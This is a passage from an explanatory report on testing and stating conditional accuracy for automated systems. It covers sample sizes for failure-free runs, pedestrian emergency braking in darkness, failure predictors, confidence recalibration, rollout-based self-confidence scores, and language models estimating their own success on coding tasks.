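0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

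The car would need 299 runs without a failure. This figure comes from a one-sided test, which puts the whole 5% at the lower end. The intervals above put only 2.5% there, which would raise the requirement to 368 runs. If the car fails once, the one-sided requirement rises to 473 runs, including the failure.

A car that only just meets the claim, with a true accuracy of 99%, has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even a car with a true accuracy of 99.9% has only a 74% chance. To pass reliably, a manufacturer therefore needs a car whose true accuracy is well above the figure it plans to publish.

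Those 299 runs cover one combination of conditions. Four levels of rain, three of light and three of fog make 36 combinations, which would need 36 × 299 = 10,764 failure-free runs. The 504 combinations in the previous section's finer scheme would need 150,696.

These counts assume independent runs, so each cell needs more runs when they are grouped by night. At 20 runs a night and a within-night correlation (ρ) of 0.3, each cell would need about 2,000 runs over 100 nights. Five runs a night would cut this to about 660 runs but take 132 nights. Adding runs to a night helps less and less, because the night's effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 3.3 here. Each cell would therefore need at least 90 wet or foggy nights, and in many places a shortage of such nights would limit testing more than a shortage of test drivers.

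Testing many cells, like searching for clusters of failures, raises the chance that at least one result is due to luck. Suppose the detector's true accuracy is just below 99% in all 36 cells. Each cell has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 299 runs, so the chance of accepting at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. This is the *multiple-comparisons problem*. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. The permitted chance of accepting a false claim is then 0.14% per cell, which requires 655 failure-free runs in each cell, or 23,580 in all.

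A manufacturer that advertises only its best cell makes the problem worse. If the true accuracy is 90% in all 36 cells and each cell is tested 50 times, there is a 71% chance that at least one cell will show 98% or better. Bonferroni's correction would help only if the manufacturer counted every cell it looked at, including those it did not advertise.

### Managing with fewer cases

The easiest way to reduce the number of test runs is to claim a lower accuracy. Supporting a claim of 95% takes 59 failure-free runs per cell, while 90% takes 29. A manufacturer that needs the stronger claim can use information from outside the cell, but every way of doing so adds an assumption.

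A *hierarchical model* borrows from the other cells. It treats the accuracies of all 36 cells as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from the whole test, and then moves each cell's result towards the overall average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose the average is 92% and the spread between cells implies that the average should count as much as 50 runs. The estimate for a cell is then

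(46 + successes in the cell) / (50 + runs in the cell)

where 46 is 92% of 50. A cell with 10 successes in 10 runs gets 93% instead of 100%, which is sensible. A cell with 400 successes in 500 runs moves only from 80% to 81%, because it has plenty of evidence of its own.

Partial pooling relies on the assumption that, before seeing the results, engineers had no reason to expect one cell to be worse than another. That assumption is often false for driving. If the detector succeeds in 6 of 10 runs in fog on unlit roads, partial pooling raises the estimate from 60% to 87%. If 60% was right, engineers relying on the pooled estimate would miss the most dangerous condition in the test. Partial pooling works better when engineers pool unlit cells only with other unlit cells.

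*Regression* builds in such knowledge. In a logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds of success (successes divided by failures) is a sum of effects, one for each level of rain, light and fog. The model needs only eight numbers to cover the 36 cells: one baseline, three for rain, two for light and two for fog. Every run in the rain helps to estimate the effect of rain, whatever the light.

The saving in tests depends on the effects of the conditions adding together. In the previous section's example, a detector lost 2 percentage points in rain by day, 3 on dry nights and 20 on wet nights. If its accuracy on dry days is 98%, a regression without a term for the combination predicts 90% on wet nights, but the real figure is 78%. Engineers can add a term for rain and darkness together, but they need tests on wet nights to estimate it. Regression reduces the number of tests needed there,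 but not safely to zero.

NIST's report recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which combine regression effects for known influences with random effects for unexplained differences, such as the difficulty of individual questions. NIST applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks. When the statistical model suited the data, it gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to a simple average, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which evaluators can check only in part.

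The statistical models can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, their results on the table questions varied more from question to question but less when the same question was repeated. If a car's results varied from night to night, it would need testing on more nights, and if they varied between runs on the same night, it would need more runs per night.

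If human labels are scarce but recordings are plentiful, engineers can use *prediction-powered inference*. A program grades every recording, people grade a random sample, and engineers use the difference between the two sets of grades on that sample to correct the program's overall success rate. Suppose the program grades 10,000 wet-night encounters and counts 94% as successes. On a random 400 of them, the program counts 95% and people count 91%. The program overcounts successes by 4 percentage points on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 94% − 4% = 90%.

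If the program and the people disagree on 20 of the 400 encounters, the uncertainty is about ±2.2 percentage points, compared with ±2.8 from the human labels alone. People would have to check about 650 encounters to match that precision without the program. The method can correct for a biased program only if the encounters people check are representative. If people checked only the clearest recordings, the correction would be too small for the rest. As with any other count, the uncertainty must also allow for encounters that share a night.

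Simulation can supply test cases for rare weather, provided that engineers compare it with real trials. Suppose a detector succeeds in 98% of 10,000 simulated encounters. The sampling error is tiny, but the simulator may be wrong. To check it, the engineers reproduce 60 real encounters in the simulator, and the detector gets the same result each time as it did in reality. Even so, 60 matches in 60 trials still allow a mismatch rate of nearly 5% at 95% confidence. The simulated accuracy of 98% therefore supports a real accuracy of only about 93%, however many more simulations the engineers run. That figure applies only to conditions like those of the 60 encounters. If all 60 took place in light rain, using the simulator for dense fog assumes that it reproduces fog as well as rain.

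### Pedestrian braking in daylight and darkness

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians warns the driver and applies the brakes if the car is about to hit someone. It is one of the few driving systems whose performance in different lighting can be compared using both crash records and track tests.

Accuracy rates are hard to calculate from crash records because police record the pedestrians that cars hit, but nobody records the much larger number that cars avoid. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, therefore compared vehicles of the same models with and without the system, which was optional. She compared their rates of pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year, and also compared their pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system could not affect. Both methods measure how much the system reduces crashes, so a 32%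 reduction doesn't mean that it detects 32% of pedestrians.

The study covered nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving vehicles from the 2017 to 2020 model years. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where Cicchino worked, vehicles with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall. For nearly 650 of the crashes, she had enough detail to separate the conditions:

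| Condition | Odds of a pedestrian crash with the system |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Artificial light at dawn, dusk or night | 33% lower |
| Night without artificial light | no difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | no reduction |
| Vehicle turning | no reduction |

The overall figure doesn't show the failure in the dark. This omission is serious because more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

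The finding of "no difference" in unlit darkness is still an estimate from a small subset of the crashes. Suppose that 100 of the 650 crashes happened in unlit darkness, split evenly between equal numbers of otherwise similar vehicles with and without the system. The 95% interval would run from about 32% lower odds with the system to 48% higher. With so few crashes, it would barely be possible to distinguish a system that is useless in the dark from one that works as well there as it does by day. Darkness also overlaps with speed, because many unlit roads have high limits, and the system showed no benefit on fast roads either.

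Track tests can separate the two. IIHS ran eight small SUVs through its standard pedestrian test in full darkness, once with high beams and once with low beams. Among the seven that did not rely on radar alone, performance generally fell enough to take a vehicle from the top rating, superior, to advanced with high beams and to basic with low beams. The radar-only Volkswagen Taos did about as well in the dark as in daylight, but it was the worst of the eight in daylight. Headlight quality did not explain the ranking, since the Toyota C-HR performed best with low beams even with headlights that IIHS rated poor. Eight vehicles are too few to settle which sensors work best at night, since only two relied on cameras alone and one on radar alone.

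Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024) used regression to share information between tests in a larger analysis of 5,894 IIHS track trials of 212 vehicles, *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*. Their model included speed, lighting, the test scenario, the system's rating and combinations of these, with a random effect for each vehicle to allow for repeated trials. They also applied a Bonferroni correction across 138 tests. On average, the systems could brake in time to avoid the mannequin at closing speeds below 67 km/h by day or with high beams at night, and below 49 km/h with low beams at night.

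This is stronger evidence that darkness itself matters than the crash study provides, because the comparison holds speed fixed. It also shows that "night" is too coarse a condition, since the headlight setting accounted for most of the difference. But Kidd and colleagues started with 6,919 trials and removed invalid trials, outliers, and trials in which the automatic brakes did not engage. The two speeds therefore describe only how well the systems brake when they engage. If systems failed to react more often in the dark, the analysis understates the harm of darkness.

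More light does not always help, either. For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 SUVs towards a crossing mannequin at 40 km/h, varying its clothing and the road lighting. Smith (2025) reports in *High-Visibility Clothes Are 'Invisible' to Autobrake Systems, Says IIHS* that the Mazda CX-5 slowed much more with 10 lux of extra lighting, but did much worse with 20. The Mazda and the Honda CR-V hit mannequins wearing reflective strips, though both at least slowed for black clothing. The Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin in all but one test. A regression that assumed steady improvement with brightness would therefore be wrong for the Mazda, and averaging the three cars' results would not give an accurate picture of any of them.

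Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports that when the motoring organisation AAA tested the most recent systems, they still failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time after dark. Unlike the crash study's percentages, this is a direct failure rate, but it applies to AAA's track and the cars it chose.

In May 2024, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued FMVSS 127, a braking standard for new cars and light trucks. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that vehicles must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph. 4activeSystems, which makes test equipment, says in its *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* that the night tests use both low and high beams and allow no contact with the pedestrian dummy.

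Passing such a test shows that a car can avoid the dummy in the specified conditions, but a few clean runs are weak evidence of how often it will. Five independent runs without contact show, at 95% confidence, only that the car avoids the dummy at least 55% of the time. A regulator could require many more runs, or rely on the manufacturer's records as evidence that the result is repeatable.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers to meet the standard from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). It cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

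## How a system works out its accuracy in the present conditions

Track tests can show how well a braking system works in darkness, but a car still has to connect that result to the dark road it is on now. The part that does this is the *self-assessment component*. It often relies on a *condition detector*, which works out the present condition from sources such as the camera, the clock and a weather service. Engineers build self-assessment components in four main ways. (With a language model, they can also simply ask for its chance of success.)

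| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of past results | The present condition | The success rate recorded in that condition | Gives every case in a condition the same number |
| Second model that predicts failures | Sensor data, or signals from inside the first model | The chance that the first model is wrong now | Needs many examples of failure, which are rare |
| Recalibrated confidence | The system's own confidence score and the condition | A corrected score | Gives no score for objects the system missed |
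| Simulated rollouts | A model of the task and its surroundings | The range of likely outcomes | Repeats any errors in the model |

### Looking up past results

To build a table, engineers test the system, record each success or failure by condition, and calculate a success rate for each condition. For the pedestrian detector tested on 1,000 objects, the table would have two rows, 98% for dry daylight and 70% for wet nights. Anyone with the test records can check these figures. On the road, the condition detector identifies the current condition and the car reports the rate from that row. If the condition detector mistakes fog for dry weather, the car reports the wrong rate. The rates in the table are calibrated by condition as long as the cases on the road resemble those in the test.

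But the table gives every case in a row the same number. On a wet night, a person under a street lamp and a person in dark clothes beside a hedge both get 70%. Over the whole test, the table has an AUROC of 0.78 because failures are much more common on wet nights. Within either condition, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, collected the kind of results that could fill such a table. They trained five object detectors on 12,424 images of clear days and tested them on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset. Their main measure was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding objects and for avoiding false alarms. These are the scores of YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather:

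| | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| People | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Trucks | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Average, including buses | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

A single figure for "night" would hide the difference between cars and trucks. The truck figure is also very uncertain, because the night images contained only 22 trucks, of which the detector found five. Even if the 22 are independent, the exact 95% interval for the share it finds runs from about 8% to 45%. Since the clear images came from a different dataset, some of the differences may be due to different cameras and streets rather than the weather.

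A lookup can also work without named conditions. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, designed a component for a robot that looks for people in an office building. A neural network turns each camera view into a list of numbers, and the component measures the distance d between the present view and the most similar one in its memory. It then calculates

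P(known) = exp(−d² / S²)

Burghouts and colleagues used a large collection of place photographs to set S so that the average distance between a scene and its nearest neighbour gives a value of about 0.5, and twice that distance gives about 0.06. If the value is too low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and stores the answer. Otherwise it reuses the answer stored with the most similar view. In a demonstration on recorded images, a person told the robot it was competent in corridors but not in a lab room, where desks and chairs hid people. On a second trip along the same route, it did not need to ask.

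P(known) measures how familiar a place looks, not how often the robot succeeds there. A robot that finds only 70% of the people in a very familiar corridor would still get a competence score close to 1 if somebody had once judged it competent there. To report a success rate, it would have to store the outcomes of its attempts as well as a person's yes-or-no judgement of its competence.

### Training a second model to predict failures

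A second model can distinguish between cases that a table treats alike. Microsoft researchers built such models for road traffic. *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, 2005; online copy 2012) describes JamBayes, a service that forecast congestion at 22 bottlenecks on Seattle's highways for more than 2,500 users. Its main model used road sensors, accident reports, the weather, sporting events and the calendar to predict when a jam would clear or when an open road would jam.

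The researchers trained the main model on three-quarters of 15 months of data and tested it on the rest. They counted a forecast as correct if it was within 15 minutes of the actual time, or if it predicted an hour or more and the wait was over an hour. Accuracy varied between bottlenecks, from 65% to 87% (77% on average) for the time until a jam cleared and from 84% to 98% (93% on average) for the time until one formed.

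These figures already form a table of past results by location. To find out when the forecasts for a particular bottleneck would fail, the researchers ran the main model on test cases and labelled each forecast as inside or outside the 15-minute tolerance. They then trained a *reliability model* to predict that label from everything the service could observe at the time. Most reliability models were simpler than the main model and depended on a few variables, such as how long a jam had lasted and how far it extended.

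A reliability model has to be correct more often than someone who always predicts that the forecast is right. If 65% of the forecasts for a bottleneck are right, the model has to be correct more than 65% of the time, and if 98% are right, more than 98% of the time. Horvitz and colleagues report that they could build models that passed this test for most bottlenecks, but they don't give the models' accuracy.

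The service used a reliability model only if its overall accuracy was high. When the model predicted that a forecast's reliability was below a threshold, the service put a question mark over the forecast on the user's phone. A driver can read a question mark at a glance, but it doesn't show whether the forecast has a 60% or a 30% chance of being right.

Engineers might use a model that predicts failures to correct the forecasts instead. Horvitz and colleagues considered improving the main model a critical goal and had begun to test boosting, which trains further models on the cases that earlier ones got wrong. But some failures can be predicted but not corrected. For example, a long jam after an accident may be a sign that any forecast will be poor, even if nothing in the data shows when the road will clear.

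Robotics researchers applied the same idea to cameras. *Introspective Perception* (2016) argued that predicting a vision system's failures from raw sensor data works better than using the system's own uncertainty. *IVOA* (2019) made a similar case for a separate model that needs no information about the vision system's inner workings. If a vision system confidently mistakes a reflection for open floor, a second model trained on earlier mistakes with reflections could still flag the error.

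The main difficulty is finding enough failures to learn from. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) points out that robots seldom fail catastrophically while navigating, so a model has few examples to learn the probability of such a failure from. Perception errors are more common, so the paper estimates the risk to the whole task using models that have learned to recognise the sources of these errors.

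Rare failures also make warnings harder to interpret. Suppose a detector fails in 2% of cases, and a second model flags 90% of the failures and 5% of the successes. In 10,000 cases it flags 180 failures and 490 successes, so only 27% of its warnings are correct. The warnings are still useful, because the detector's accuracy is 73% in flagged cases and 99.8% in the others. A car should report those two rates, since the 90% describes only the second model.

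For a car, the most dangerous failure is often an object that the detector misses altogether, and several recent monitors look for such misses. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a detector has missed any person in an image. The model compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a sign of failure. *TRIM* (2026) monitors lidar detectors over several frames. On the driving dataset nuScenes, it separated failures from successes better than an otherwise matching single-frame monitor.

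A run of missed detections matters more than a single one. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which the tracking software loses a stopped car ahead after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed the car in 10% of frames and the misses were independent, 14 in a row would almost never happen. But a detector that misses a car in fog in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so a low miss rate per frame doesn't guarantee a low crash rate.

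Regulation may make such monitors more common. The EU's AI Act and the vehicle safety specification ISO/PAS 8800 both call for monitoring safety-critical AI systems while they run, according to *LFA* (2026), which proposes a monitor for camera-based detectors.

### Robots that label their own errors

To train a failure predictor, engineers need the right answers as well as the system's answers. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes two ways for robots to collect the right answers without human labelling. A few robots in a fleet can carry a better sensor, such as lidar, which provides a reference for the cheaper cameras that the whole fleet uses. Or a robot can use later observations to correct earlier ones, because its estimate of an object's position usually improves as it sees the object from more places. Either way, the difference between the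 original estimate and the better one gives the error. A second neural network, the *introspection function*, learns to predict that error from the image.

Rabiee and Biswas applied the method to ORB-SLAM, a program that tracks a robot's position by following distinctive points from one camera image to the next. The introspection function predicted large errors for points on shadows, reflections and glare, and the program then gave those points less weight. They tested it on more than 7 km of real driving around a college campus and more than 60 km in a simulated city, setting aside separate trips for the test:

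| | Original program | With introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between failures, real robot | 357 m | 621 m |
| Mean distance between failures, simulation | 313 m | 450 m |
| Position error, real robot | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Position error, simulation | 18.2% | 12.3% |

The gain depended on how difficult the conditions were. On KITTI, an easier public driving dataset, the average position error was 0.77% with or without introspection. In two simulated trips, the version with introspection failed more often than the original because it rejected unreliable points during fast turns and couldn't find enough good ones to replace them.

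These results show that the predicted errors were useful, but not that they were calibrated. In a more direct test of the predictions, Rabiee and Biswas used a neural network that estimates the distance to every point in an image. They counted an error of more than 1 metre as a failure. They compared the introspection function with an *ensemble*, in which three copies of the distance network process the same image and disagreement between them serves as the warning.

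| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection, familiar simulated city | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Ensemble, familiar simulated city | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Introspection, new simulated neighbourhood | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Ensemble, new simulated neighbourhood | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Precision is normally the share of warnings that are correct, and recall the share of failures that get a warning. On these measures the separate model had no clear advantage in the familiar city and did slightly worse in the new place, although it needs less computing than an ensemble. Another method flagged almost nothing but still had a recall of 0.50, which suggests the paper averages recall over failures and successes. If so, the introspection function's recall of 0.87 doesn't mean it caught 87% of failures.

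Rabiee and Biswas emphasise that their method did best on negative log likelihood, which scores the stated probabilities themselves. But the values they report are below zero, which is impossible for this measure when the outcome is either failure or success. We don't know what they calculated, so we can't tell how well calibrated the probabilities were.

An introspection function can also go out of date. If engineers retrain the perception system, its errors change and they have to retrain the introspection function too. Rabiee and Biswas suggest starting the retraining from the old version to save computation, assuming that small updates to the perception system don't change its errors much.

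### Conditions learned from images at BAE Systems

A failure predictor may give an accurate probability of failure without identifying a condition that a person could recognise. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, by Michael Planer and Jen Sierchio of BAE Systems, describes the company's attempt to provide both under DARPA's CAML programme. The team generated 80,000 images in the robot simulator Gazebo, in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night. It used half of them to train a neural network to estimate the distance from a self-driving car to obstacles. The car had to manoeuvre around any obstacle within 8 metres.

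The team then measured the network's performance on the training images and used a *hierarchical Dirichlet process* to find the conditions that affected it. This statistical method is best known for finding topics in collections of documents. A topic is a group of words that tend to appear together, and each document is a mixture of topics. When applied to images, the method treats each image as a document and its measured features as words. One topic might correspond to darkness, and an image might be 70% darkness, 20% rain and 10% something else.

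Engineers don't have to choose the number of topics in advance. In a basic Dirichlet process, suppose that n items already have topics and n_k of them belong to topic k. Before anyone looks at the next item's content, its probabilities are

P(existing topic k) = n_k / (n + α)

P(new topic) = α / (n + α)

where α controls how easily new topics appear. If α is 1, the tenth item has a 10% chance of starting a new topic and the thousandth has a 0.1% chance. The content of the items then shifts these probabilities, so a group of images unlike any before can still form its own topic. The hierarchical version makes all the images draw on the same topics in different proportions, so that "darkness" means the same thing in every image.

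BAE Systems also gave the process data on the network's performance and its "strategy", the paper's term for a group of similar activity patterns inside the network. This steers the process towards conditions that affect the network, rather than differences that affect only how a scene looks. Other models then predicted strategy and performance from the learned conditions. If the network responded to a dark image with a strategy it normally used only in sunshine, the system could treat this as a warning.

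| Measure | What it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How well the system identified the conditions that affect performance | Above 95% |
| Correctness | How often it predicted the network's strategy correctly | 90%, or 100% when it predicted a range of likely strategies |
| Fidelity | How well predicted performance matched actual performance | 80% with a few combinations of conditions, 99% with all the detail of the learned conditions |

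The paper gives no result for reliability, the programme's fourth measure, which it takes to mean how often the network meets an operator's requirements.

The rise in fidelity from 80% to 99% suggests that finer conditions allow much better predictions, but the percentages are hard to interpret because lower Brier scores are better and the paper doesn't explain how it converts them into a fidelity percentage. If fidelity is 1 minus the Brier score, a system that always states a probability of 0.5 would get 75%. A fidelity of 99% would be impressive if the network succeeded about half the time, but if it succeeded 99% of the time, a system could get the same score by stating 0.99 for every image, without distinguishing any conditions.

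The self-assessment component will also tend to overstate accuracy because it learns from results on training images, and neural networks usually do better on those than on new images. Very narrowly defined conditions could also fit the peculiarities of the training images. The paper doesn't state whether the scores come from the other 40,000 images, and it gives no confidence intervals.

The short company paper also reports no tests outside the simulator. A high coverage score is easier to obtain in a simulator because engineers have a complete list of the conditions they created, such as rain and darkness, and can check which ones the system found. Nobody has such a list for a real road. The results justify testing the method further, but they don't show that a real car's stated accuracy in rain would be calibrated.

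### Recalibrating confidence within each condition

Most detectors already attach a confidence score to each object they report, and engineers can correct these scores without building a new model of failure. A common correction is *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues found effective for image classifiers in their 2017 paper on calibration. For a stated probability p, it divides the logarithm of the odds by a number T:

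corrected log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) / T

If T is above 1, the correction moves scores towards 0.5. Engineers choose the value of T that best fits test cases with known outcomes. To recalibrate by condition, they choose a separate T for each one.

Suppose the detector from the 1,000-object test gives every object a score of 0.97. It is right 98% of the time in dry daylight and 70% on wet nights, so the best values of T are 0.89 in daylight and 4.1 on wet nights. With these values, the car's stated accuracy is 0.98 in daylight and 0.70 on wet nights. A single T for the whole test would be 1.16, and the car's stated accuracy would be its overall accuracy, 0.952, in both conditions.

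Real scores vary from object to object. With T at 4.1, a wet-night score of 0.99 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.63. Their order stays the same, so the correction doesn't improve discrimination among objects on wet nights. But it can improve discrimination across conditions. For example, a daytime score of 0.90 becomes 0.92, so it now ranks above the wet-night score that fell from 0.99 to 0.75.

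Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If only 40% of the wet-night answers with a score of 0.97 were right, engineers would need another number that shifts all the scores down, and enough cases to estimate it. The 70 successes in 100 wet-night cases are consistent with a true accuracy from 60% to 79%, and recalibration doesn't narrow that range.

Recalibration also does nothing about objects that the detector never reports. Mahin and colleagues calculated ECE over only the objects that each detector reported. For YOLOv8n, a lightweight detector, the ECE was 0.016 on clear days and 0.014 at night, so its confidence looked slightly better calibrated in the dark. But the share of people it found fell from 45% to 25%, a drop that the ECE does not reflect.

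The other types of detector had much larger errors in their confidence. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night. A correction fitted only to clear days would probably leave some of this error, so these detectors are better candidates for separate corrections for each condition.

Engineers can deal with missed objects by fixing an acceptable miss rate and adjusting the detector to meet it. A detector reports only objects whose score is above a threshold, so a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a separate threshold for each kind of weather, using *conformal risk control*. In the standard version of this method, engineers take n test images from one condition, measure the average share of objects missed, and choose the highest threshold for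 which

(n · average miss rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ permitted miss rate

The extra 1 allows for the detector missing everything in the next image. If the permitted miss rate is 20% and there are 99 test images, the average miss rate on them can be at most 19.2%. With only four test images, it has to be zero. As long as new images resemble the test images, the expected miss rate stays within the limit.

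With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed more than the allowed 20% of objects in fog on DAWN, a dataset of driving images in bad weather. With separate thresholds, it met the limit in every kind of weather in DAWN, and also at night on a second dataset, but it produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image, depending on the condition. A claim that a car finds 80% of objects in fog should therefore include the false-alarm rate.

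### Simulating the task ahead

When a task takes many steps, success depends on the plan as well as on perception. A robot can estimate its chances by simulating the task many times before it starts and counting the results. Each simulated attempt is a *rollout*. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, whose authors worked mainly at the University of Colorado Boulder, uses rollouts in a framework called *factorized machine self-confidence*. The framework divides self-confidence into five factors:

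- outcome assessment, or whether the plan is likely to give acceptable results
- solver quality, or whether the planning method is good enough for the task
- model quality, or whether the robot's model of the world matches what it observes
- alignment, or whether the robot is pursuing what the user intended
- past experience, or how similar tasks have gone

The paper works out calculations for outcome assessment and solver quality, while the other three factors are less developed. For outcome assessment, the user first sets the lowest acceptable result, z*. The robot runs its rollouts and records the total reward from each. Let U be the average amount by which results exceed z*, counting zero for those that fall short, and let L be the average shortfall, counting zero for the rest. In its simplest form, the score is

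score = (U − L) / (U + L)

The score runs from −1 to 1. In one of the paper's examples, a task has two equally likely results, −5 and 25, and the lowest acceptable result is 0. U is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and L is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the score is (12.5 − 2.5) / (12.5 + 2.5), or about 0.67. This indicates fairly high confidence even though the robot has only a 50% chance of an acceptable result, because the possible gain is five times the possible loss.

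The score is therefore not an accuracy, and reading it as one could be badly misleading. The paper's main example is a delivery truck that has to avoid a motorcycle gang that wants to steal its doughnuts. The truck loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 for reaching its destination. Suppose every trip lasts five steps, so a delivery earns 500 points and a capture loses 1,500. If the truck succeeds in 75% of rollouts, U is 0.75 × 500 = 375 and L is 0.25 × 1,500 = 375. Because U and L are equal, the score is zero despite the 75% success rate.

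The paper also discusses a version that ignores the size of gains and losses and uses only P, the share of rollouts that are acceptable. The score is 2P − 1, so the truck would get 0.5, from which a dispatcher could recover the 75%. This version suits a conditional accuracy claim better because people can compare P with the share of real deliveries that succeed.

In one simulation of 10,000 rollouts, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached its destination, and the score was negative. The truck was already following the best plan available under its model, so the low score reflected a difficult task. In three other simulations, the score rose as the road network offered more ways to escape. A dispatcher could use such a score to decide whether to send the truck.

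The solver-quality factor deals with trucks that can't calculate the best plan in the time available. It compares the rewards from the truck's quick planning method with those from a trusted reference method. The reference method is often too slow to run for every task, so the framework uses a trained model to predict how the two would compare. The calculation assumes that each method's rewards follow a bell curve. According to the paper, this can be a poor approximation for the truck, whose rewards have one peak for deliveries and another for captures.

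Rollouts are only as accurate as the model that generates them. If the real gang is faster than the simulated one, the estimate will be wrong however many rollouts the robot runs. The model-quality factor should detect this by comparing predictions with observations, but it is one of the three factors that still need a full calculation.

For a self-driving car, the simulator has to include perception errors. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that fog density and the height of the sun were the weather parameters that most affected object detection. If a simulator assumes perfect detection, its forecast will be the same for a trip at noon as for one in evening fog. It needs realistic detection rates for both conditions, which engineers would have to get from tests on real roads.

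## Asking a language model how well it will do

A language model can answer questions about its own accuracy in words, without a separate component like those that engineers build for detectors. But the answer depends on what the user asks. Suppose an accountant plans to give a model a batch of tax questions. The accountant could ask about:

- *In-advance confidence*: the chance that the model will answer a particular question correctly, before it tries
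- *After-the-fact confidence*: the chance that an answer it has just given is correct
- *Task-level accuracy*: how often it answers tax questions correctly in general

Only a statement of task-level accuracy is a conditional accuracy claim, with "tax question" as the condition. It should match the model's average in-advance confidence on tax questions, because that average equals the success rate when the confidence is calibrated. If the model claims 75% accuracy on tax questions but its in-advance confidence on them averages 90%, at least one figure is wrong, and the accountant can see this without checking any answers.

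Evaluators who test a model on a thousand tax questions with known answers get a thousand outcomes to compare with the confidence it stated before each answer, but only one success rate to compare with its task-level claim about tax questions. To find out whether the model's task-level claims are generally reliable, they need to test it on many kinds of task.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, distinguished a model's confidence before answering a question, called P(IK) for "I know", from its confidence after answering, called P(True). A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so an evaluator can ask it whether an answer is correct and read off the probability of "yes". Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so most of the studies below used a number stated by the model instead.

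### Coding tasks and contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate in advance their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could use it to solve a task before giving its estimate.

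Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. Newer and larger Llama and GPT models did no better than older ones. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, measured by AUROC, seemed to improve. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, however. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

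In a second experiment, each model was offered a series of contracts, each for one coding task, and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

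With these stakes, any contract with a better than even chance of success is worth accepting. A model that states 0.8 for the harder tasks and 0.9 for the easier ones will therefore accept them all and break even, despite having some discrimination. If it accepted only the half it rated highest and 60% of those succeeded, it would earn 0.5 × ($0.60 − $0.40) = $0.10 per contract offered.

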